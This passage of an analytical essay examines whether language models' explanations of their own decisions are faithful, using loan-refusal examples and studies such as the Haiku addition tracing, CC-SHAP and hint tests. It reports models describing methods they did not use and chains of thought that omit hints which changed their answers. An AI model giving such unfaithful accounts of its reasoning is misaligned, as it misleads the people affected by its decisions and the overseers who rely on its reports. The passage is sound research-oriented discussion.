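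An applicant therefore doesn't need to know how the model reaches its decision, but someone repairing the model might. Changing one number in the subtraction rule could alter decisions at every income, while changing one entry in the table would alter them at only one. If the explanation described the wrong method, an engineer would look for a rule that isn't there.

In one awkward case, an ordinary explanation does seem to depend on the route a model takes to its decision. Suppose the model that checks income first, and stops if it is too low, has a twin that applies the same two limits but checks debts first. The two always make the same decisions. Our applicant fails both limits, so each model refuses after its first check. "Because income is low" correctly describes what happened in the first model, but the twin never checked income. This seems to be a real difference under the US rule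 on refusal notices, which calls for the factors a lender actually considered. However, a neural network may process the whole form at once, and then there may be no fact about which limit it checked first.

The argument for inner workings is therefore strongest for explanations of *how* a model reached an answer. It applies to explanations of *why* mainly in cases like this one, where two reasons compete and either would be sufficient.

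### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a real model misdescribing its method. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

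To find out what the network had done, the researchers built a second network that approximately reproduces the first one's activations but has parts, called features, that are easier to interpret. A feature might respond to numbers that end in 9. The researchers then traced which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer.

The researchers found two parallel paths. One worked with approximate sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other worked with last digits, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. A total that is near 92 and ends in 5 must be 95. They repeated the tracing on the conversation in which the model had explained itself, and found the same features behind its answer.

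They also tested the last-digit feature by replacing it. The feature was active when the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When they substituted a feature that handles two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit feature does what they said it does.

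Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights towards correct predictions. If so, the model has the separate processes that Parcalabescu and Frank had described as a possibility.

The researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured a small fraction of what the model was doing, so a carrying step could be hidden in a part they did not trace. The model's account is also not wholly wrong, since people who add 6 and 9 usually remember the answer too. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation is an approximation and so loses information. On a generous reading, "I added the ones" roughly describes the last-digit path, but nothing in either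 path corresponds to carrying a 1.

An ordinary self-consistency check would not detect the error. If a tester changes 59 to 58, the model's explanation implies an answer of 94, and a model that adds correctly will output 94 whatever method it uses.

Someone who judges faithfulness by behaviour can reply that methods also differ in the mistakes they produce. A person who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. Forgotten carries always make the total too low, and they occur only in sums that need a carry. A method that combines a rough total with a last digit would also make mistakes in sums that need no carry, such as 31 + 54 = 85. If the rough total were 91, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 95, which is ten too high. A tester could give the model thousands of sums, with and without carries, and count how often its answers are too high or too low in each group.

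A model that never gets two-digit sums wrong gives the tester no errors to count. She could try longer numbers, although the model might add those differently. She could also look at the probability the model gives each wrong answer, which still counts as behaviour.

This reply works for addition. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 may be refutable from its behaviour, much as the postcode model's account was. But the tester has to know which errors to look for, and Lindsey and colleagues discovered the two paths by looking inside the model. The reply also doesn't help with the subtraction and table models, which always give the same answers, including any mistakes.

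### Chains of thought as claims about method

A chain of thought is largely an account of how the model reached its answer, so the dispute matters more for it than for a one-line reason. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpreting a model in a way people can trust. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, 17 of 27 did so.

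They call a chain of thought faithful if it is procedurally correct and accurately reflects the model's decision process. The second condition is close to Parcalabescu and Frank's definition. The first is harder to defend. Jacovi and Goldberg say we should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. If a model applied a foolish lending rule and said so, its chain of thought would describe the model accurately but be unfaithful by this definition.

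In one example, the model calculates the third side of a triangle with sides of 5 and 12 as 16, when it should be 13. A few lines later it adds 13 to the other two sides, without mentioning any correction, and reaches the right perimeter of 30. Following the written steps would have given 33, so some of the work that produced the answer must be missing from the text.

A reader can catch this mistake without examining the model's internals. Barez and colleagues also propose that a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, which a tester can check by rerunning the model. Much of their case against chains of thought therefore rests on behaviour, but to establish that a chain is faithful, they want causal tests grounded in the model's internals. This fits the view that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. However, they do not insist that every written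 step match an internal computation, so they face the question of how close the match must be, which Parcalabescu and Frank left open.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank tried to get closer to the model's inner workings with a measure called CC-SHAP. It compares how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. They argue that the two patterns should be similar if the explanation is faithful.

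The measure relies on Shapley values, which divide a result fairly among everything that contributed to it. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Shapley value of token *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ val(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − val(*S*) ]

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the input, and *S* is any set of them that leaves out *j*. The number of tokens in *S* is |*S*|, and val(*S*) is the probability that the model gives to its output when it can see only those tokens. The second bracket is the difference that revealing *j* makes. The first bracket is a weight, and the sum over every possible *S* gives the average difference across all the orders in which someone could reveal the tokens. (Parcalabescu and Frank print the formula without a factor of 1/*N*, but this cancels out in their next step.)

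Suppose a loan application consists of just two words, "£30,000" and "Northgate", the name of a district, and that each counts as one token. The bank's model refuses with these probabilities:

| Words the model can see | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "£30,000" only | 0.2 |
| "Northgate" only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If "£30,000" comes first, it raises the probability by 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2. If it comes after "Northgate", it raises the probability by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.2. For "Northgate" the two increases are 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.6. The two Shapley values add up to 0.8, the difference between the probability with neither word and the probability with both.

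Dividing each value by the sum of the absolute values then gives contributions of 0.25 for "£30,000" and 0.75 for the district, "Northgate".

The model then explains, "because income is low". The tester repeats the calculation for every token of the explanation, using the probability of that token in place of the probability of refusal, and averages the results. Say that "£30,000" contributed 0.75 to the explanation and "Northgate" 0.25. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two patterns, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and can fall as low as −1:

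(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6

An explanation that drew on the two words in the same proportions as the decision would have scored 1.

Real inputs are much longer. An input of 100 tokens has more than 10³⁰ possible subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample about 200 of them, and even then one example takes around four minutes. They ran the measure on eleven open models, and the average scores ranged only from −0.11 to 0.18 when the models explained why one sentence did or did not follow from another. Evidently, the answers and the explanations mostly depended on different words.

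CC-SHAP can reveal inconsistencies that edits to the input miss. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, rarely changes its answer when a tester inserts words, so it can look perfectly consistent. CC-SHAP shows that GPT-2 nonetheless uses the input differently when it answers than when it explains its answer.

But CC-SHAP measures which words influenced an explanation, regardless of what the explanation means. If the bank's model had said, "your district played no part," the word "Northgate" might well have contributed 0.75 to that sentence, giving a false statement a perfect score. If the decision had depended on income alone, the same sentence would be true, but it would probably score badly because the model had to draw on the district to mention it. Similar contributions are therefore not strictly necessary for faithfulness either.

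Parcalabescu and Frank classify CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, though they think it takes a step towards measuring faithfulness. It uses more detailed evidence than a test that records only the model's final answer. But it is still calculated entirely from the probabilities of outputs, given inputs with some words hidden, and uses no weights, activations or circuits. The subtraction model and the table model would give the same probabilities for every such input, so CC-SHAP would give their explanations the same score, although only one of the explanations is true.

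## The case that there is no single verdict on faithfulness

Some researchers doubt that there is one right answer to whether an explanation is faithful, though both those who judge explanations by a model's behaviour and those who judge them by its inner workings expect one. Jacovi and Goldberg think a yes-or-no verdict sets a standard that explanations are unlikely ever to meet. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the usual tests are too unreliable on language models to show whether an explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues think the word "faithful" is so imprecise that two tests can give opposite answers without either being wrong.

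### Degrees of faithfulness

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers kept proposing ways of explaining models, and others kept finding inputs on which the explanations did not match the model. They called this trend unproductive because they thought such an input must always exist. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it leaves information out. They appealed to the pigeonhole principle, arguing that a model can reach its outputs in more ways than there are short explanations. Some explanations must therefore cover several processes, and on some inputs they will not match what the model does.

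The argument works for an explanation that is meant to stand in for the model. If the bank summarises its model as "we refuse everyone who earns under £35,000", and the model also uses debts, the summary will be wrong about somebody. The argument works less well for an explanation of a single decision. The model may have processed refusals at £20,000 and £30,000 differently, but "because income is low" can be true of both, even though it is incomplete.

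In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the claim for explanations that pick out part of an input and imply that every input containing that part gets the same label. The one-word review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative, so even quoting the first review in full cannot explain its label in this sense. They prove that such explanations can succeed on every input only if no input is contained in another with a different label. They checked ten datasets, covering molecules, proteins and film reviews, and nine broke that condition. In the film reviews, 21% of the items appeared inside an item with the opposite label, though this figure is inflated because the dataset includes fragments of its own sentences.

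The proof does not apply to the loan form. No completed form is part of another completed form with the same fields, so quoting the whole form always works, even if it is useless to the applicant. Weinbauer and colleagues also say their idea of sufficiency doesn't carry over to counterfactual explanations. Certain kinds of explanation must therefore fail somewhere on a certain kind of task, but explanations in general need not.

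Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to be able to say that a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. They suggested grading a method's faithfulness by model and task, since explanations might be reliable for film reviews but not for answering questions. They also suggested grading it by region of the input, down to single inputs. Madsen and colleagues found that the most faithful type of explanation differed from model to model, which fits grading by model and task.

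Suppose the bank's model explains 1,000 refusals and reruns bear out 920 of the explanations. We could call the model's explanations 92% faithful on this task, but that figure averages 1,000 separate verdicts, and each applicant received only one letter. To an applicant, 92% is at best the chance that the letter is right. If the explanations held up 99% of the time for people far below the income limit and 55% of the time for people close to it, the bank could give a better estimate by reporting each group's rate separately. Grading makes the results more useful, but it still requires a verdict on each explanation.

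A single explanation can also be partly right. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts a model mentions in its explanations with the concepts that most affect its answers. It aims to measure how faithful explanations are and to show how they are unfaithful. The second aim matters because a score can hide which parts of an explanation are wrong. Suppose the bank's model used income and postcode but named income and employment. The applicant would want to know that postcode affected the decision and employment didn't, which a score of 50% wouldn't show.

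Any such score also depends on how heavily it penalises length. A model that lists every field on the form will never omit a factor that mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied the tradeoff between short and comprehensive explanations in 75 models from 13 families. Someone has to decide how heavily to penalise superfluous reasons, because the right penalty can't be determined from the model's behaviour.

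### Randomness, wording and stored knowledge

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that alter the input are unsuitable for self-explanations, because models produce random outputs, are sensitive to wording and rely on knowledge from training. A changed answer may therefore have nothing to do with the detail being tested, and an unchanged answer may be equally misleading.

A careful tester can deal with much of this. Suppose the model refuses our applicant in 95 of 100 runs, and in 60 of 100 after the tester changes the postcode. Before attributing the difference to the postcode, she does another 100 runs with a change that should be irrelevant, such as writing "Street" for "St". If the model still refuses in about 90, sensitivity to wording explains only a small part of the drop. If it refuses in 62, she has learned almost nothing about the postcode. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly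 recommend repeating runs and measuring sensitivity to wording separately. This takes 300 runs, whereas a simple check takes two.

Sometimes a test should reveal that a model relied on stored knowledge. A model might read a passage about France and name Paris as the capital "because the passage says so". If it gives the same answer after the tester deletes the relevant sentence, the explanation looks false. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that if an explanation attributes a prediction to certain features, and masking them does not change the prediction, the explanation does not reflect the true basis of the decision. But the model might have relied on the sentence the first time and on its memory only once the sentence was gone. The deletion shows that the model did not need the sentence, but not whether the model used it.

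An altered text may be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, and a text written by the model may contain patterns it favours because they are its own. Testers can avoid some of these problems by taking their comparison cases from real data, but they often have to remove words, and how they remove them affects the result. *ICE* (2026) compares two ways of doing so. Deleting words gave higher faithfulness scores than the alternative on short film reviews, but lower scores on long reviews for most models. The scores were for word importances calculated from the networks, not for self-explanations, but tests of self-explanations use similar edits.

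These are good reasons to distrust a verdict based on one edit and one run, but they don't rule out that a better experiment could determine whether an explanation is faithful.

### Explanations that people can act on

Because faithfulness is so difficult to test, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by their actionability as well, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. A faithful explanation may be too technical to help in this way. They imagine a model that sets out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to a doctor. They would have the doctor evaluate the model's text as arguments rather than as an account of its reasoning.

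They also set a limit to this proposal: "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." Actionability is supposed to complement faithfulness, not replace it. The limit clearly holds for our loan applicant, who would waste a year raising their income if the bank gave income as its reason but the model had reacted to the postcode.

The limit less clearly applies to the doctor. She can check each piece of evidence against the patient in front of her, and sound evidence remains sound even if it didn't influence the model. Faithfulness matters when people act to change what the model will decide, or to correct or contest what it has already decided. The applicant is in that position, so usefulness can't replace a verdict on faithfulness, though it can help determine which true statements about the model the applicant needs.

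### Three choices that the definition leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues study explanations that select or score features of an input, such as words. They point out that nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it means. A list of highlighted words, for example, could mean that the output depended on those words, or that those words would have been enough to produce it.

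The two readings can lead to opposite rankings. Suppose a model reads an applicant's letter and refuses with probability 0.90. One explanation highlights a set of words, A, and another highlights a different set, B. The tester runs the model on each set alone and on the letter without that set.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with only these words | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Probability without these words | 0.80 | 0.40 |
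| Sufficiency: drop when only these words remain (lower is better) | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Comprehensiveness: drop when these words go (higher is better) | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

A scores higher on sufficiency and B on comprehensiveness. The words in A are nearly enough on their own to produce a refusal, but the rest of the letter leads to one almost as often without them. The words in B are less likely to produce a refusal on their own, but removing them from the letter reduces the chance of one much more.

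If we combine the measures into one score, the winner depends on how we weight them. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B, so B wins. If we count sufficiency twice, A gets 0 and B gets −0.10, so A wins. The order changes when the weight on sufficiency passes 1.6, and nothing about the model indicates what that weight should be.

Reporting sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately can be more informative. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which examines explanations across languages, considers the case where a model explains a text from another language in English. If sufficiency rises while comprehensiveness falls, the cited evidence is a good summary that could justify the answer alone, but the model could have reached the same answer from other parts of the text.

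Shanklin and colleagues describe the open choices with a general formula for the faithfulness of an explanation *e*:

Faith(*e*) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], where ω ~ ν

The tester draws comparisons ω from a range of possible comparisons ν. Each comparison pairs the original input with an altered version. The tester uses a rule ℓ to assess the model's response to each comparison, then combines the assessments using 𝒜, usually by averaging them. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, between the original text and the same text with the chosen words deleted, and the assessment is the drop in the model's score. Other measures use many random deletions and correlate the observed drops with those the explanation implied.

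They rewrote eight established measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They also built a model with four input features for which sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure each rank a different explanation first.

Such conflicts could arise because researchers disagree about what faithfulness is, or because they measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a third diagnosis, that researchers share an incomplete idea of faithfulness and complete it in different ways. All eight measures compare an explanation with the model's scores on particular inputs. They differ in what the explanation is taken to claim, which alternatives the claim covers and how strictly it must hold.

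The agreement is partly a product of the framework, however, because it covers only measures that depend on the model's scores for different inputs and excludes those that alter the model itself. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Parcalabescu and Frank hold a view of that kind. They disagree with those who test behaviour about the standard itself, and specifying the three choices would not resolve that disagreement.

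### Which reasons a bank should give

Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to the notices US lenders send to applicants they refuse. The rules require a lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal but do not prescribe one way of choosing them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the refused applicant with the profile of an approved one. Their procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors on the form, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

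The main reason for a refusal can depend on which approved profile the bank compares the applicant with. The subtraction model takes twice our applicant's £8,000 of debts from their income of £30,000, and refuses the application because the result, £14,000, is below £20,000. That result is £46,000 lower than the result for someone who earns £70,000 and owes £5,000, and income accounts for £40,000 of the gap and debts for £6,000. It is £7,000 lower than the result for someone who earns £31,000 and owes £5,000, who just passes, and income accounts for £1,000 of that gap and debts for £6,000. The main reason is therefore income in the first comparison and debts in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same.

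Here the setting favours one comparison, because an applicant wants to know why the bank refused them instead of approving them, and what they would have to improve. Shanklin and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the applicant with someone close to the pass mark. The official commentary on the rules gives a similar method as one of its examples, in which the lender uses average scores for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this comparison, but they illustrated the procedure with a much more favourable profile.

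Factors that work together cause more trouble. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only if both are present. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

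Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time has the opposite weakness. If the penalty applied when *either* factor was bad, correcting just one would change nothing, and neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice unresolved. People who disagree about it can still agree about the model, in which each factor's share is 2 and correcting either one lowers the score by 4. They disagree about which of these facts makes something a principal reason.

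### Eleven older models under the same tests

Parcalabescu and Frank ran published faithfulness tests on the same eleven open models, the newest from 2023, and showed that the tests' results can differ widely. They used five tasks with 100 examples each. The table shows the share of explanations that passed each test for two of the models, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first test applies to explanations written after the answer, and the others to chains of thought.

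| What the tester does | The explanation passes if | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts words into the input | the answer stays the same or the explanation mentions the words | 65% | 58% |
| Suggests a wrong answer | the answer stays the same or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1% | 100% |
| Cuts the reasoning short | the answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | the answer changes | 57% | 0% |
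| Adds a mistake to the reasoning | the answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Rewords the start of the reasoning | the answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2's chains of thought are perfectly faithful by two tests and completely unfaithful by three. All five scores follow from GPT-2's tendency to keep the same answer. Keeping the answer counts as faithful when the tester suggests a wrong answer or rewords the reasoning, and as unfaithful when the tester removes or corrupts the reasoning. The results are therefore consistent with each other, since GPT-2 was not swayed by the suggestion and did not use its reasoning.

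Llama 2's range of 1% to 65% also covers two kinds of explanation, from chains of thought at 1% to explanations given after the answer at 65%, so these are not two verdicts on the same explanation. When Llama 2 reasoned first, it answered 32% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, so there may not have been much reasoning for it to report.

Chance also affects the results. With 100 examples, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests three times for seven of the models on one task, the results of the existing tests varied a lot because the models wrote new explanations each time.

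More recent comparisons still find disagreement. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two measures of faithfulness to explanations by four models and got conflicting labels for about half of them. They concluded that nobody should treat a single measure as the truth about faithfulness. But that figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because for one of the measures they labelled the top quarter of scores faithful and the rest unfaithful. If the other measure labelled half of the explanations faithful and the two were unrelated, they would disagree on 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 50% of the explanations. If it labelled three quarters faithful, the two would disagree on at least half, even if they ranked the explanations identically.

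In the second measure, the tester edits the explanation to support a different answer, shows it to the model and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. This may measure how easily an explanation can sway the model more than whether the original explanation was true.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, made a cleaner comparison by applying two measures to the same claims. They gave models 100 invented clients, each with 18 characteristics, and asked them to recommend one of 13 financial advisers and name the three characteristics that most influenced the choice. They tested whether a characteristic was necessary by changing it and counting how often the recommendation changed. They tested whether it was sufficient by hiding the other 17 and counting how often the recommendation stayed the same. The study covered three Claude models, Gemini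 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

The two measures ranked the three named characteristics rather differently. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 would mean complete agreement. In a second task, rating prompts for risk, it was between 0.38 and 0.87. Each score came from only three runs, so some of the mismatch may be noise. Pawar and colleagues conclude that people should treat an explanation as a set of testable claims about behaviour, not as a verified account of why the model gave its output.

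The two measures agreed in one respect. When the models rated prompts, the risk they named most often was a jailbreak attempt, meaning an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. But by both measures, harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings. Anyone who relied on the explanations to learn which risks mattered most would have been misled.

### The range of inputs

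Even when everyone agrees to test sufficiency, their verdicts may differ. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency from highlighted words to explanations of any form, and proves that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the range of inputs and how common each input is.

For example, whether "because income is low" is enough to account for a refusal by the model that refuses only people with both a low income and large debts depends on who applies. If 95% of the low earners who apply to the bank have large debts, knowing that an applicant's income is low is nearly enough to predict a refusal. If the bank starts lending to students, and only 20% of the low earners among them have large debts, the same explanation of the same model is a poor guide to which students it will refuse.

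A tester can list the possible inputs when they have a fixed form, but with ordinary text she has to specify which alternatives count. Nguyen and colleagues have the model itself write alternative inputs that fit its explanation, so that the test reflects which inputs are likely under the model. By this measure, explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. The results agreed with those of more targeted tests where those were possible.

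This is a reasonable way to test whether a model's explanation is sufficient under the model's own assumptions, but it may be a bad choice for the bank. If those assumptions put nearly all low earners in debt, "because income is low" will score well even if the actual applicants are students with no debts. A bank that wants to know how well its letters describe its decisions should use its real applicants.

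### Whether the measures contradict each other

Two measures contradict each other only if they give different answers about the same claim. In the letter example, "the words in A are nearly enough" and "the refusal depends more on the words in B" are both true. Someone who asks which explanation is more faithful has not yet said which claim they want to check. Shanklin and colleagues say that definite judgements are possible once someone has made the three choices. Their argument therefore supports the conclusion that there are several facts about an explanation's faithfulness, rather than none.

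Some disagreement between measures is ordinary error, which more runs and better controls can help identify. If two measures disagree because of random outputs or clumsy edits, these changes should bring their results closer together. But no number of extra runs would make A and B change places in the table, because the two measures would still be measuring different things.

Developers could also abuse the freedom to choose a measure. A developer could calculate ten measures and publish only the one on which its model did best, and each figure would be correct. Choosing the measure before seeing the results would prevent this, as would letting the people who depend on the explanation choose the measure.

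Some explanations are unfaithful under any of these choices. If the bank's model writes that the postcode "played no part", but changing only the postcode reliably turns the refusal into an approval, the statement could be called faithful only on a very strained reading.

Explanations in words also have an advantage over highlights, because they can be specific about what is being claimed. "Because income is low" is vague, but "we would have approved this application at an income of £45,000 with everything else unchanged" gives a tester a specific input to try, an expected result and only one comparison to make. More exact explanations therefore leave less room for conflicting verdicts about the model's behaviour.

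## Whether an explanation that predicts behaviour is therefore faithful

If an explanation of a model is true, reading it should help people predict what the model will do with other inputs. Researchers now measure this improvement, partly because an older test no longer works on some leading models.

### Hint tests

The older test, called a hint test, puts a suggested answer in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation acknowledges its influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a version that starts with an ordinary multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers B. The tester picks another option at random, perhaps D, and asks the question again with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" added at the start. The tester keeps the case only if the model switches to D, since the hint probably caused the switch.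 Another language model then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion, and the explanation is counted as faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that nobody can label a model's answers with their true causes. A hint test avoids this problem for one cause, the hint, because the tester inserted it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made the method well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased models in several ways, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied six kinds of hint to models that write long chains of thought before they answer. When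 a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training with rewards made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs (about 29%). Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, so the low figures for the first two models do not hold for all reasoning models.

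The rate also depends on whether the tester checks the model's reasoning or its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Young reports that the method of classification also matters, with three methods giving overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

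Zaman and Srivastava object to the scoring. They argue that a chain of thought has to compress a lot of computation into a few sentences, so one that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed. They then replaced the failed chains with three dots. For Llama 3.2 3B and one kind of hint, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so in those cases the chain had contributed to the answer. But a chain of thought can lead a model to answer D without revealing that the professor's remark caused the model to generate reasons for D.

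They also gave the models more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that the mentions were missing mostly because of compression. However, a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its chains has an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, and a user normally sees one attempt. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or in marks beside the options.

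An omission matters if it leads readers to draw the wrong conclusion from the rest of the explanation. Leaving out a minor factor does the bank's applicant little harm, but if the model leaves out the factor that decided the case, the applicant will expect the wrong outcome next time. A hint that changed the answer is a deciding factor, so Zaman and Srivastava's distinction does not excuse most of these failures.

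### Why the signal fades

A hint test can only score the cases in which the model follows the hint. If a model switches its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions and admits the influence in 75 of them, the tester can report a rate of 25% with some confidence. If a later model switches on four questions and admits it in one, the rate is again 25%, but four cases are too few for that rate to mean much, and if the model never switches, there is no rate to report.

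This has happened with some of the leading models. In a post about their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring the hints and that Anthropic had retired the test by the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card for Sonnet 4.5 says that Anthropic had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. It did not affect the open-weight models in Young's study, which still followed more than a quarter of the hints.

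A model that has learned to ignore hints is harder to mislead, which is an improvement, but we can't tell from this how well it explains the influences that remain. The bank's model might disregard a note saying "the branch manager thinks you should approve this" and still refuse people because of their postcodes while giving their incomes as the reason.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

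Simulatability measures how well an observer with the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. It doesn't require the tester to trick the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied it to explanations in ordinary language. In the paper's simplest example, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

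GPT-4 did something similar. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca, it said yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly was not hard to find. Although the explanation was sensible and factually correct, it was a bad guide to how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

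To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing and calculated

precision = (follow-up questions on which the model gave the implied answer) / (follow-up questions for which the explanation implied an answer)

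They separately measured how varied the remaining questions were, because an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question is of limited use.

On yes-or-no questions that needed several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Chains of thought were no more precise than explanations written after the answer. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01, where 1 is a perfect match), although people agreed somewhat with one another about plausibility (0.39). Optimising explanations for human approval would therefore not have made them more precise.

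The measure can at least detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

But a precision of 80% does not show how much the explanation contributed. Someone who knows that penguins can't fly, and that GPT-4 usually gets such questions right, can predict its answer about penguins without reading any explanation. To find out what the explanation adds, we also need to know how well people predict without it.

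### Measuring the gain

Mayne and colleagues made this comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer to it and a slightly different question, and predicts the first model's answer to the new question. It then predicts again with the explanation in view. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain is

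gain = (*A* with explanation − *A* without explanation) / (1 − *A* without explanation)

Suppose the predictor is right about 700 of 1,000 new loan applications without the explanations and 780 with them. The improvement is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08. The largest possible improvement was 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. A gain of 100% would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations. A gain of 0% would mean that they left accuracy unchanged, and a negative gain would mean that they lowered it.

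Dividing by the room for improvement lets us compare models that are easy to predict with models that are hard to predict. Going from 950 correct predictions to 965 is a gain of 30%, slightly more than in the first example, although only 15 more predictions are right. But when little room remains, a few lucky guesses can change the result a lot.

The 80 extra correct predictions are a net figure, so a gain of 27% does not mean that 27% of the explanations are faithful. The explanations might have corrected 80 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 200 and caused 120, and the second possibility would worry an applicant far more.

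### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

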